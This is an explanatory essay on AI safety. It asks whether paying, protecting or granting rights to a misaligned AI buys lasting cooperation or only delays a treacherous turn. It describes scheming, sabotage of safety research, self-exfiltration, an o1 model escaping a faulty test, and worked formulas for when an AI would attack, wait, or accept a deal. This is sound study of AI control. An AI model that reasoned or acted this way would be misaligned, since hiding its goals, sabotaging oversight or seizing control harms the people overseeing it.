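# Whether good treatment secures a misaligned AI's cooperation or only delays its defection

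## The question and the terms it depends on

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) cannot yet ensure that a system will pursue the goals they intend. Researchers mainly try to address this problem through alignment, which means giving the system the right goals, and control, which means monitoring and restricting it to prevent damage whatever its goals turn out to be. Some lawyers, philosophers and safety researchers also propose treating AI systems well, by protecting them, paying them or giving them legal rights, so that even a system with unwelcome goals would gain more from working with people than from fighting them. Critics reply that such a system would accept the good treatment while it was weak and turn on people once it could win.

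Suppose a company that has so far run its newest model only in-house catches it trying to copy itself to outside servers. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an introduction for general readers to proposals for making deals with AI, begins from a case like this. The company now suspects that the model has goals of its own, but it does not know what they are or how often the model has acted on them unnoticed. It could delete the model, or retrain it and hope that works. It could also offer the model money or computing time to use as it likes, on condition that it works in good faith and admits what it has done. If the model accepted and gave no trouble for two years, the company would still not know whether it would keep cooperating once it could leave without permission. A model with a lasting reason to cooperate and a model that was biding its time would have behaved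 alike for those two years.

### Misalignment, scheming and defection

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users do not want. It need not be conscious or bear people any ill will. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses "goal" in a thin sense, in which a system has goals if its actions tend to bring about certain states of the world rather than others. What an AI "wants" can be understood in the same way. Misalignment also comes in degrees. Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by forty percent, and point out that the owner would much rather have one that overlaps by eighty. A company therefore has reason to replace even a system that does a good part of what it should.

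Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals by hand. The system starts by acting more or less at random, and training strengthens whatever actions earn a reward. Many different goals can lead to the same rewarded actions, so good results in training don't show which goal the system has learned. In one well-known case, engineers trained an AI to steer a boat through a race in the video game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting objects along the course. The AI circled in a small lagoon, hitting the same objects repeatedly, and never finished the race. The reward was wrong in that case, but a system can also learn the wrong goal from a sound reward. Another team trained an AI to gather apples in a game world full of monsters, where it could also pick up shields for protection. When the researchers put it in a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields it no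 longer needed.

Observers could see that those two systems had gone wrong. Watching does not help with scheming, in which a misaligned AI hides its goals and behaves well for strategic reasons. To do this, the AI has to predict what people will do and plan around it. It must in some sense know that it is an AI, that people are checking its behavior, and that they would shut it down or retrain it if they saw its goals. Salib and Goldstein note that a misaligned system without these abilities would be a much smaller threat, since it would not anticipate being shut down. They also describe an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deliberately produced a misaligned version of Claude. In testing, it reasoned that it should look aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. Because the researchers built in the misalignment, the experiment is evidence that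 a model can reason this way, but hardly any evidence about how often models come to do so unprompted.

A schemer that mostly behaves well may still misbehave occasionally. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional scenario set in March 2028, in which a model called CoCo-Q does nearly all the software engineering at an AI company. It would like to seize power but correctly judges that it cannot, so it mostly does its work and occasionally, quietly sabotages research that might expose or change its goals. It also finds security holes in its data center but leaves them alone, because none leads to a plan worth the risk of discovery. CoCo-Q never tries to take over, but the deployment of its successor, CoCo-R, in December 2028 ends in a takeover.

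A misaligned AI defects when it stops cooperating with people and starts acting against them, at the extreme by taking control from them. CoCo-Q's sabotage and an AI's attempt to smuggle out a copy of itself are both small-scale defections, but the dispute over good treatment is mostly about AIs taking control. Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to do that, because it won't achieve its goal if people shut it down or rewrite the goal.

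### Three kinds of good treatment

The proposals all aim to give a misaligned AI something to lose, but they differ a good deal in what they would give it.

Decent treatment protects an AI from the outcomes that are worst for its goals: harm, deletion, or forced changes to the goals themselves. For example, a company treats a retired model decently if it keeps the model in storage and occasionally runs it. This protection is limited, because an owner forbidden to delete a model could still, as Salib and Goldstein observe in discussing what they call basic negative rights, give nearly all of its computers to a better-aligned successor or keep it working on the owner's projects around the clock.

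Payment means giving an AI resources in return for cooperation. Redwood Research describes a donation to a foundation whose trustees look after the AI's interests. In return, the AI might demonstrate how it can deceive its developers, or stop sabotaging their safety work. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal, possibly years later. The AI needs a foundation because it is not a legal person, so it cannot hold the money or go to court to claim it. The arrangement therefore depends on the trustees, and the company that funds them, keeping their promises.

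Enforceable rights are meant to reduce that dependence. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them, as corporations already do. If an AI agreed to supply the cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power, and the buyer took the cure but withheld the computers, the AI could sue. They would withhold the rights to reproduce, to improve oneself and to keep one's affairs private, because they think these would make AIs more dangerous. They take no firm view on the right to vote.

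These measures can be combined, but people who favor one do not always think another is necessary. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, told Transformer that legal rights would make deals easier to enforce over time but are not required for them.

This section considers good treatment as a safety measure. Many people who want protections for AIs want them for a moral reason, because AIs may some day be able to suffer. The safety argument does not need that premise, because it concerns only how an AI's behavior responds to what people offer it. On Pan's account, an AI qualifies as a partner for a deal if it acts like one, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it.

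### Low, moderate and high power

How an AI responds to an offer depends on what it could get by refusing. Salib and Goldstein therefore sort AIs into three classes by power. People can reliably control a low-power AI, even if its interests conflict sharply with theirs. Salib and Goldstein put present systems in this class, noting that GPT-4's owner could switch it off at once. A moderate-power AI has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but it would risk a great deal by trying. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity while losing almost nothing itself.

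An AI's power class depends on the expected outcome of a conflict with people, not on a test score. Salib and Goldstein describe moderate power as roughly human-level capability, with wide margins on either side. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it can mislead in both directions. An AI less intelligent than most people may be more powerful than the rule suggests, because it can copy itself instantly and work day and night. An AI much more intelligent than any person may fall short of high power, because people who expected to lose could destroy much of what it hoped to seize. An AI that is short of money now isn't necessarily low-power. If a little more money would make it a serious threat, it might get that money by persuading people or making them promises, in which case people never reliably controlled it.

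Whether an AI is low-power or moderate-power depends on people's position as well as on the AI. The same model might be low-power in a closely guarded data center and moderate-power after the company has let it run most of the company's research. Redwood Research guesses that a misaligned AI's prospects improve drastically at about that point, when AIs can do all the work of developing new AIs, partly because people can then no longer follow what the AIs are doing.

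Salib and Goldstein use the term "high-power" a little loosely. They first define a high-power AI as one able to overpower humanity. Later, when they ask how legal rights could backfire, they also require that it have nothing left to gain from trading with people. An AI that was sure to win with few losses but would still profit from human labor meets only the first definition. The ability to win with few losses is the better test because it leaves open whether a high-power AI would gain from trade.

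An AI also acts on its own estimate of its chances, and that estimate can be wrong. A low-power AI that overestimates itself may attack and lose, while a much stronger one may hold back because it suspects that an apparent opportunity to defect is a test.

### Lasting cooperation and delay

People who say that good treatment "works" can mean that the AI keeps cooperating even after it becomes able to win, either because it still gains more by cooperating or because its goals have changed. This lasting cooperation is what most people would hope for from a peaceful settlement with AIs.

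They can also mean that the AI cooperates while a conflict is too risky and defects once the odds have shifted. In that case, good treatment has only postponed defection. Salib and Goldstein accept this as the worst case for their proposal to grant AIs rights, which would at least delay a conflict that would otherwise come at once. But they also describe how the delay could make things worse. A moderate-power AI uses its new rights to build up wealth, uses the wealth to become a high-power AI, and attacks when people can no longer win. Had the conflict come earlier, people might have won it, with heavy losses, and been more careful afterwards.

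Good treatment may instead delay defection long enough for people to make use of the time. Redwood Research thinks, for example, that a deal with CoCo-Q could have kept CoCo-R out of use, because CoCo-Q could have shown its developers that it was misaligned and stopped spoiling their safety research. CoCo-Q would have needed to keep its side of the deal for some months, at a time when it had no good alternative, but it would not have needed to become loyal to anyone.

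Showing that good treatment would usefully delay a misaligned AI's defection therefore doesn't show that its cooperation would last. Even if there is good reason to doubt that it would last, the delay could still be useful. The two sides of this debate can talk past each other when they don't separate these questions.

Which AI made the deal also matters. A model is a set of numbers, called weights, from which a company can run thousands of copies at once. It is unclear whether a bargain with one copy binds the others, or whether it still binds the model after more training. A successor such as CoCo-R may have entirely different goals and no obligation to keep its predecessor's promises.

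### Who holds which view

Salib and Goldstein argue that rights to make contracts, own property and sue would make peace the better strategy for both moderately powerful AIs and the people who deal with them. They think decent treatment alone would not reliably do this, based on comparing what each side stands to gain from attack and from restraint.

Redwood Research is hopeful about deals with early misaligned AIs, those with at most about a one percent chance of gaining lasting control of the future themselves or through a successor. It expects that powerful AIs whose ambitions grow with the resources available would ignore a deal and try to take over.

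In *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by the research organization Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (2026) argue that companies should train AIs to prefer a modest payment they can count on to a gamble on controlling everything. A misaligned AI with that preference would cooperate for small wages, as long as it thought it was more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. They do not expect this condition to hold for AIs that are nearly certain to win.

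The skeptics' central worry is best known as the treacherous turn, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, and more so as it gets smarter, until it is strong enough to strike.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute apply the worry to promises in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for their book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI that makes a deal while people can still shut it down would not honor the deal once it became a superintelligence, and that people could not identify an exception in advance. They allow that weaker AIs may keep their deals, and they do not recommend mistreating today's AIs.

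## Why a misaligned AI might cooperate only until it can win

Skeptics of good treatment argue that an AI's cooperation while it is weak is poor evidence of what it will do once it can win.

### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes a society that wrongly concludes from accurate accident data that smarter AI is safer. Companies put AI systems in charge of trains, cars, industrial robots and military vehicles. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a drone fires on civilians. Investigators trace the accidents to the systems' poor judgment, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. Researchers later build a much more general system and test it in a sealed-off environment, where it behaves better as they make it more intelligent. By then the people who warned of disaster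 have been wrong many times, and whole industries depend on the technology. The researchers let the system out, with catastrophic results.

Greater intelligence made trucks and drones safer because their accidents came from incompetence. A misaligned AI under test may be scheming, and greater intelligence makes it better at that. In the treacherous turn, as Bostrom describes it, the AI strikes "without warning or provocation". It is not taking revenge, so people could not prevent the turn simply by treating the AI well and giving it nothing to resent.

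*Treacherous Turn*, a short entry on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes two abilities that an AI gains as it grows stronger: taking by force what it previously had to trade for, and stopping its operators from shutting it down or changing its goals. Until it has these abilities, trade may be its best option. People who deal with the AI during that period may be right that it prefers cooperation but wrong about what it will prefer later.

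An AI need not plan its defection from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do that only in the intended way, by giving helpful answers, being pleasant and making money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happy more reliably. If it is strong enough to act on the idea, it does. If not, it may hide the idea until it is strong enough. If the sponsor had asked it earlier whether it would ever do such a thing, it could have said no without lying.

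An AI could behave this way without caring about its own survival. In another of Bostrom's cases, the AI expects that if its programmers shut it down, they will build a successor with similar goals. It might then deliberately malfunction in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure think they have learned something and trust the next system more. A promise not to delete this AI would give it little reason to cooperate.

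### Why a promise might not hold it

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a deal in which a company lets a young AI grow into a superintelligence, and the AI promises in return to devote a significant share of the universe's resources to a future people would like. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they give two reasons to expect the AI to break its word. It probably won't value keeping promises for its own sake, and once it is a superintelligence, nobody can punish it for breaking one.

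Yudkowsky and Soares explain human honor as a shortcut. People who deal with one another repeatedly benefit from a reputation for keeping their word, but the benefit comes late. Natural selection could more easily produce a general distaste for cheating than a habit of cheating only when it is safe, so people sometimes keep promises even when doing so leaves them worse off. An AI could instead work out directly when a good reputation is worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would produce the same shortcut. If it did produce some taste for keeping promises, they expect that taste to take a strange and unhelpful form in a superintelligence.

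As a human precedent, they point to Europeans who broke treaties with Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist. They acknowledge that some European factions mostly kept their agreements, and that some rulers elsewhere generously rewarded foreign supporters they no longer needed. The examples show that a side that becomes much stronger often breaks its promises, but not always. The pessimistic conclusion about AIs therefore depends more on the claim that an AI would lack the kind of honor that restrained some of these people.

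An AI's concern for its reputation can also end. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play repeatedly, a player who betrays the other can expect retaliation in the next round, but betrayal in the last round can't be punished. Yudkowsky and Soares think a real relationship reaches its last round when one party becomes so strong that the other has no realistic chance of ever retaliating. An AI could watch for that moment, and people might not notice when it came.

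Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a case in which an AI and its developers would both gain from a binding deal, because a reckless rival developer is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy humanity and the AI. The AI's developers cannot tell whether it would still honor the deal once it became a superintelligence itself. It might be lying, or it might be mistaken about what it will want by then. If the AI offered them tools for checking, they would have no way to know whether the tools worked. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI's promise, with some caution, to one made by a four-year-old. The child may be sincere, but most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at that age.

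Most proposals for good treatment require less of the AI than this. A company that pays an AI a wage needs it only to keep preferring the wage to an attack, not to hand over part of the universe years later. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a survey of reasons why deals might fail, points out that people could probably confirm only in hindsight that an AI had refrained from a takeover. The arrangement is therefore only as reliable as the AI's preference for the wage.

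### The odds at which an AI switches

*Risk-Averse AIs* treats the AI's decision as a choice between two gambles and assumes, for simplicity, that a failed revolt and a broken promise both leave the AI with nothing. If the AI attacks, it gets everything with probability p, its odds of winning. If it cooperates, it gets what people offered with probability q, its trust in payment. Let A be the value to the AI of the offer, and B the value to it of everything it could seize. The AI cooperates only if

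q × A > p × B

Dividing both sides by B gives the odds of winning at which the AI switches from cooperating to attacking:

p = q × A / B

Suppose the offer is worth a fifth as much to the AI as everything it could seize, and the AI thinks there is an even chance that people will honor it. The AI cooperates if its chance of winning is below 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent, so with a 15 percent chance it attacks. If enforceable rights raised its trust in the offer to 90 percent, the threshold would rise to 18 percent, and the same AI would cooperate. If people also made the offer worth half as much as everything it could seize, the threshold would be 45 percent. With no offer the threshold is zero, so an AI with any chance of winning does better to attack. Salib made the same point to Transformer, saying that an agent with no cooperative options is left with the uncooperative one.

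Good treatment raises the switching point, but p rises towards it as the AI becomes more capable. As long as the AI would rather have everything than the offer, A is smaller than B and the switching point stays below 100 percent, so an AI that keeps getting stronger will eventually pass it. Its behavior then changes abruptly even though its goals and treatment have stayed the same, which is the pattern Bostrom describes.

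The speed of AI progress determines how long good treatment makes a difference. In the example with 90 percent trust and the smaller offer, good treatment keeps the AI from attacking only while p is between zero and 18 percent. If p rose gradually, the AI might spend years in that range. *A taxonomy of barriers* warns that with very fast progress, there may be little time between when people can control an AI without a deal and when no deal they can offer would satisfy it. An AI whose p rose from 1 percent to 90 percent in a single round of training would skip nearly the whole range.

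Good treatment gives an AI a reason not to attack only if it would lose that treatment by attacking. If a company promised to keep a model's weights in storage whatever it did, the model would expect them to be kept even after a failed revolt, so the promise would give it almost no additional reason to hold back. A promise that lapsed if the model attacked would give it a stronger reason, but some people who support decent treatment on moral grounds may not accept making it conditional.

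A large payment can also increase the AI's odds of winning. An AI that values every unit of resources equally and has even odds of winning would demand more than half of all resources to cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill note that an AI with that much might soon be able to seize the rest. If the AI were risk-averse in resources, it could value a small payment nearly as much as having everything, and the danger would be much smaller.

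In a 2024 Twitter thread, Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect that the AIs companies build will want far more than people can offer. He argues that companies earn more from AIs that persist at hard problems, so a company that built an easygoing AI would soon replace it with a more driven one. He cites a security test in which OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model searched the surrounding network, found a misconfigured system that let it start programs, and launched a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the answer. This shows that the model was determined to finish an assigned task, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would want unlimited resources for its own goals.

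Yudkowsky also argues more generally that if training gives an AI a hundred drives, using more energy can probably always serve at least one of them a little better. This makes it likely that the AI would prefer everything to any smaller amount, but it does not show how strongly. If the other ninety-nine drives are easily satisfied and matter more to the AI, A could still be close to B. The switching point depends on the relative weight of the drives, which the argument does not establish.

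An AI past its switching point might not spare people, even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave us that light to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need a reason to pay. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page on the book's website, makes the same point with the example of keeping forty-one stones in the house, which is easy but which hardly anyone does.

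A slight fondness for people would be reason enough for an AI to spare them, and some critics of the argument expect AIs to have at least that much. *But why would the AI kill us*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the reply that giving an AI even a little concern for people, and having it last as the AI becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment altogether. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that the right sort of care is a narrow target. An AI might care about people in a way that did them no good, like the AI that fitted its sponsor with electrodes.

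### Waiting for better odds

The rule so far compares accepting the offer with attacking now. An AI whose chances of winning are improving could instead accept the offer, behave well and attack later.

Suppose an AI has a 5 percent chance of winning now and would have a 95 percent chance in a few years. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. If the AI were sure it would still be in place by then, it would wait. But the company may first replace it with a newer model or retrain it to have different goals. If the AI thinks the chance of that is 90 percent, waiting gives it a 0.10 × 0.95, or 9.5 percent, chance of winning. That is better than 5 percent, so it waits. If it thinks the chance is 97 percent, waiting gives it only a 0.03 × 0.95, or 2.85 percent, chance of winning, so it attacks now. The two options are equally good when the chance of replacement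 or retraining is a little under 95 percent.

| Chance of replacement or retraining before the odds improve | Value of waiting | Value of attacking now | The AI's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 5% | Wait |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% | Wait |
| 90% | 9.5% | 5% | Wait |
| 97% | 2.85% | 5% | Attack now |

These figures leave out any pay the AI collects while it waits. Pay makes waiting more attractive, particularly if the AI can keep the money after being replaced, for example because a foundation holds it. At a 97 percent chance of replacement, pay worth 3 percent of everything would raise the value of waiting to nearly 6 percent, enough to stop the AI from attacking at once.

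Redwood Research argues that an early misaligned AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. The AI in the example has a 5 percent chance of winning now, which is already above Redwood Research's limit for an early AI. An AI with a much smaller chance would gain little by attacking now or by waiting, and might prefer a deal.

Now suppose the company promises never to delete or retrain the AI, and the AI believes it enough to lower its estimate of the chance of replacement from 97 to 50 percent. The value of waiting rises from 2.85 to 47.5 percent, so an AI that would have attacked immediately, with a 5 percent chance of success, now holds back. If it isn't replaced, it can attack later with a 95 percent chance of success. By itself, the promise only postpones defection, because it removes the AI's need to hurry without giving it a reason to give up on attacking. On these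 numbers, the AI's overall chance of taking control rises from 5 to 47.5 percent.

The company could keep its promise only for as long as the AI behaves well, which would discourage early sabotage. But an AI waiting for better odds of winning would also behave well, so this condition wouldn't distinguish it from an AI that intends to cooperate permanently.

Whether a promise encourages a model to wait and attack later depends on what the company promises, though. A model in storage while other AIs run the company cannot attack when an opportunity arises. If the company promises only to store a retired model, and perhaps to run it again once people are safe from it, the model can hope for a future benefit but has little chance to take control. A promise to keep the model working with its current access would give it a much stronger reason to wait for a chance to attack.

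The AI's choice also depends on what would replace it. So far the example has treated replacement as a total loss, but it would not be one for Bostrom's AI, which expects a successor with similar goals. Suppose the chance of replacement is 97 percent, and the AI thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its successor would share its goals and later have the same 95 percent chance of winning. Waiting is then worth about 12 percent instead of 2.85 percent, and the AI waits even without a promise. Redwood Research thinks it is hard to know how often successive models would have similar goals. It suggests that companies could make similar goals less likely by changing how they train each generation. An AI that cared only about what happened to itself would gain nothing from a successor's victory.

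The later choice is also much harder to influence than the earlier one. Once the AI has a 95 percent chance of winning, people can keep it cooperating only if q × A / B is above 95 percent. If the AI is 90 percent confident that it will be paid, no offer is enough, even one it values as highly as everything it could seize. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this limit applies even to risk-averse AIs.

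### Five assumptions

The conclusion that good treatment can only postpone defection rests on five assumptions.

1. The AI's goals cannot be satisfied cheaply. If a modest offer were worth almost as much to the AI as everything it could seize, the switching point would be close to q, and the AI would cooperate until it was about as sure of winning as of getting paid.

2. People end up with nothing to offer. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an index page on Yudkowsky and Soares's site, sums up their view that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem an AI might have. If an AI still gained from human work after it became able to win, it would lose something by attacking. Yudkowsky grants that a stronger party can often gain from trading with a weaker one, but he denies that it always gains more from trade than from taking what the weaker party has.

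3. Promises cannot outlast a shift in power. If someone could still punish the stronger side for breaking an agreement, or if people could reliably tell what an AI would do once it was stronger, then an AI might have a practical reason to keep a promise even without any sense of honor.

4. Nothing useful happens during the delay. The example simply assumes that the AI's odds rise from 5 to 95 percent. If people used the time to discover its goals or to build defenses, its later odds might be no better than its present ones.

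5. Treatment changes the AI's payoffs but not its motives. The choice rule takes the AI's goals as given, so that good treatment can make cooperation more profitable but cannot make the AI want a different outcome. If the way people treated an AI also shaped its goals, an AI that had begun by cooperating for the pay might no longer want to attack by the time it could win.

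## How much an AI would have to be paid not to rebel

The skeptics' argument assumes that a modest payment is worth little to a misaligned AI compared with everything it could seize. Whether that is true depends on how much the AI values additional resources once it has some.

### An AI that values every unit equally

*Risk-Averse AIs* uses the example of an AI that has ended up wanting paperclips. If it values each new paperclip as much as the last and can always turn one more unit of resources, such as money or computing time, into one more paperclip, then it values resources linearly. With an even chance of winning the universe by rebelling, it would cooperate only if offered more than half the universe.

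Even that figure assumes the AI is certain to be paid. By the choice rule, an AI that values resources linearly cooperates only for a share larger than p / q, where p is its chance of winning and q is its trust that it will be paid. With a 50 percent chance of winning and 90 percent trust, it needs about 56 percent of all resources. With 51 percent trust, it needs about 98 percent.

An offer that large would strengthen the AI and give up most of what people hoped to protect. The AI would also have good reason to doubt that people would hand over half the universe. Redwood Research points out that people can make up for weak credibility by offering more, but that an implausibly high offer can itself reduce credibility. Past some point, raising the offer lowers q, which raises the required payment again.

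Many unintended goals would take far fewer resources to satisfy. An AI might care about its own well-being in a way that people could easily provide for, or about a near-term cause such as animal welfare. It might want only a limited number of paperclips. Redwood Research also suggests that an AI might prefer deals to aggression partly for something like moral reasons. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that refusing an AI with such modest goals "needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one". It recommends that developers consider giving the AI what it wants, as long as they haven't caught it behaving dangerously and doing so wouldn't make it less useful or more ambitious.

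Nobody knows whether the first dangerous AI would have a goal that a small payment could satisfy. Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose that companies train AIs to be risk-averse about resources, whatever else the AIs end up wanting.

### The price for a risk-averse AI

The target they recommend is a formula for how much an AI values its wealth:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, counting both what it owns and the present value of the payments it expects, e is about 2.718, and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. With α at 0.01, $40 is worth 0.33 to the AI, $100 is worth 0.63 and $1,000 is worth 0.99995, and no amount is worth more than 1. This AI prefers a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100, because half of 0.63 is less than 0.33.

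To find the price of its cooperation, suppose that a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing and a successful one leaves it with so much that the value is practically 1. Attacking is then worth p. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is worth q × (1 − e^(−αx)), so the AI cooperates if

q × (1 − e^(−αx)) > p

Solving for x gives the smallest payment that works, where ln is the natural logarithm:

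x > (1/α) × ln(q / (q − p))

The main example in *Risk-Averse AIs* sets the AI's odds of winning at 50 percent and its confidence that it will be paid at 51 percent. The formula gives 100 × ln(51), or a little over $393, which Thornley and MacAskill round up to $394. A risk-neutral AI would want 98 percent of the universe on the same odds. If the risk-averse AI discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day has the same value as the $394.

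The expression in brackets in the cooperation rule stays below 1 however large the payment, so cooperation is always worth less than q. A large enough payment therefore secures cooperation if p is less than q, and no payment does otherwise. The same limit applies to an AI that values resources linearly, since the most anyone can offer it is everything. Risk aversion makes deals affordable for almost any p below q, but it doesn't change the limit.

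| Odds of winning (p) | Trust in payment (q) | Share of everything a linear AI needs | Payment with α = 0.01 | Payment with α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 2% | $2 | $20,000 |
| 50% | 51% | 98% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 50% | 90% | 56% | $81 | $811,000 |
| 89% | 90% | 99% | $450 | $4.5 million |
| 95% | 90% | No deal possible | No deal possible | No deal possible |

The last column describes an AI with an α 10,000 times smaller. This AI hardly avoids risk when the sums are small, and it would be about equally happy with a sure $1,000 or a 50% chance of $2,001. It still becomes cautious when the stakes run to many millions. In the main example it would cooperate for about $3.94 million by Thornley and MacAskill's rounding, or roughly $1,000 a day. They think a highly capable AI's work would be worth far more than that. Trainers could thus miss their target by a wide margin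 and still get an AI whose cooperation people could afford.

An AI can also be too risk-averse to cooperate. Suppose it could either cooperate, with a 51 percent chance of receiving $394, or try to steal $10, with a 99 percent chance of success. It cooperates if its risk-aversion coefficient α is 0.01, but steals if α is above about 0.07. At that level, extra money adds so little value for the AI that it prefers a near-certain $10 to a roughly even chance of $394.

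Economists call this pattern constant absolute risk aversion. Thornley and MacAskill prefer it to other kinds partly because it limits how much the AI can value any prize. Without a limit, for any payment there would be some prize large enough to justify even an attack that was very unlikely to succeed. The AI's choices between gambles also don't depend on its wealth, whereas a person with a million dollars will often take a bet that a poorer person would refuse. Saving its wages therefore wouldn't in itself make the AI bolder, but it could make the AI more dangerous if the savings improved its odds of winning.

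### One wage or a million

A company may run a very large number of copies of one model. If each copy cares as much about money going to the others as about money going to itself, paying one copy 10 cents a day is enough. If each cares only about its own pay, the company has to pay all of them, and *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying every copy to be safe. For a copy that writes 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, 10 cents a day is about 1.2 cents per million tokens, roughly a thousandth of what the leading companies charged for their best models in 2026.

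Paying a million copies would then cost $100,000 a day. If the copies had the smaller α and wanted $1,000 each, paying them would cost $1 billion a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that a company could defer much of the pay, or offer one large payment for admitting misalignment and then run fewer copies of a model that turned out to be misaligned.

The daily wage also assumes that a copy expects to collect it for many years. A copy that answers one customer's question and then closes would never collect much of the $394 at 10 cents a day. Unless that copy cared about later copies, the company would have to promise it the whole sum at once. A copy with 90 percent trust would need only $81, but that is still a lot for one conversation. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times the minimum, which would cover some of the gap.

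### Training an AI to be risk-averse

Some of the methods in *Risk-Averse AIs* resemble what companies already do. Companies could add risk aversion to the written description of a model's intended character and train on that, or train on documents that portray AIs as risk-averse. They could also train a model to give the right answers to questions about hypothetical gambles.

Thornley and MacAskill also propose training with real money. In one version, the AI chooses between a sure $4 and an even chance of $10, then spends whatever it receives as it likes, subject to vetting. The trainers reward it for choosing as the formula prescribes. With α at 0.01, it should take the gamble, because it should hardly mind risk at such small stakes. Training therefore has to teach the AI how cautious to be at each scale, which is harder than teaching it to be cautious in general.

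Another version attaches payments to the training that AIs undergo anyway. Whenever the AI earns a reward, it also receives money, and the trainers set the amount so that the value it places on its wealth rises in proportion to the reward. Suppose each completed task raises that value by 0.1. With α at 0.01, the first task pays $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. An AI that maximizes its reward then acts as if the ninth payment were worth no more to it than the first. The trainers don't need to know what odds the AI assigns to anything, and the AI learns risk aversion and useful skills together.

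This method teaches nothing about risk if a task can only be passed or failed, because every AI, cautious or not, would try to pass. For such tasks, Thornley and MacAskill suggest letting the AI bet on its own success.

### What experiments have found

Language models already have attitudes to risk, although nobody set out to give them any. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 models on economic decisions and found that their preferences were stable but differed widely between models. Training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more cautious, and a 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2–8% fall in its appetite for risk. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared the choices of 20 models under risk with those of human subjects and found that the models fell into distinct groups.

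Models' risk preferences in simple problems may not carry over to complex ones. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) assigned models different personas. The models chose reasonably in simplified settings but did worse in more complex ones. A decision about whether to take over the world would be complex, and its stakes would be far larger than those of the gambles in such studies.

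Nobody can safely train a model by giving it real chances to take over the world, so the Forethought proposal depends on caution learned over small sums carrying over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026). They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it imaginary gambles over astronomically large quantities of resources. One option represented rebelling, with a lower chance of a vastly larger prize, and another represented cooperating, with a higher chance of a moderate prize.

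The model chose to cooperate in about 2 percent of cases before training and about 70 percent after training on worked examples of cautious answers. The rate was 52 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39 percent with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. The effect also appeared in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families. These are large changes for so little training, but the best method fails in about three cases out of ten, which is still too often for a safeguard, and Zhang and colleagues do not consider it reliable.

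A model might also do well on such a test by learning a shortcut, such as picking the option with the better chance of a gain, without becoming averse to risk in general. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by changing the form of the question. In the original form, the model might read that it has $70,000 in the bank and must choose between an 86 percent chance of winning $28,000 and a 78 percent chance of winning $890,000. If its gamble fails, it loses the $70,000. The formula favors the $28,000 gamble, although the other is worth far more on average. Other versions placed the decision inside a longer task, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", made the model act through a software tool, or let it divide up a budget instead of choosing from a list.

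They also tried a different kind of training. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and put one into the instructions of a frozen copy of each model. They then trained a second copy, without the description, to respond as the first would to 960 open-ended decisions, none of which looked like the test questions.

In the two sizes of Qwen, the best models trained this way made the risk-averse choice on the altered questions 90 and 95 percent of the time. The models trained on the test's own format did so between 46 and 57 percent of the time. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the list of options, these models often recited an answer in the format they had learned and staked the whole budget on the gamble, which looks a lot like a shortcut. But in the two Gemma models, the older training did as well or better,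 and the larger Gemma became too cautious, refusing favorable gambles whenever the choice was close.

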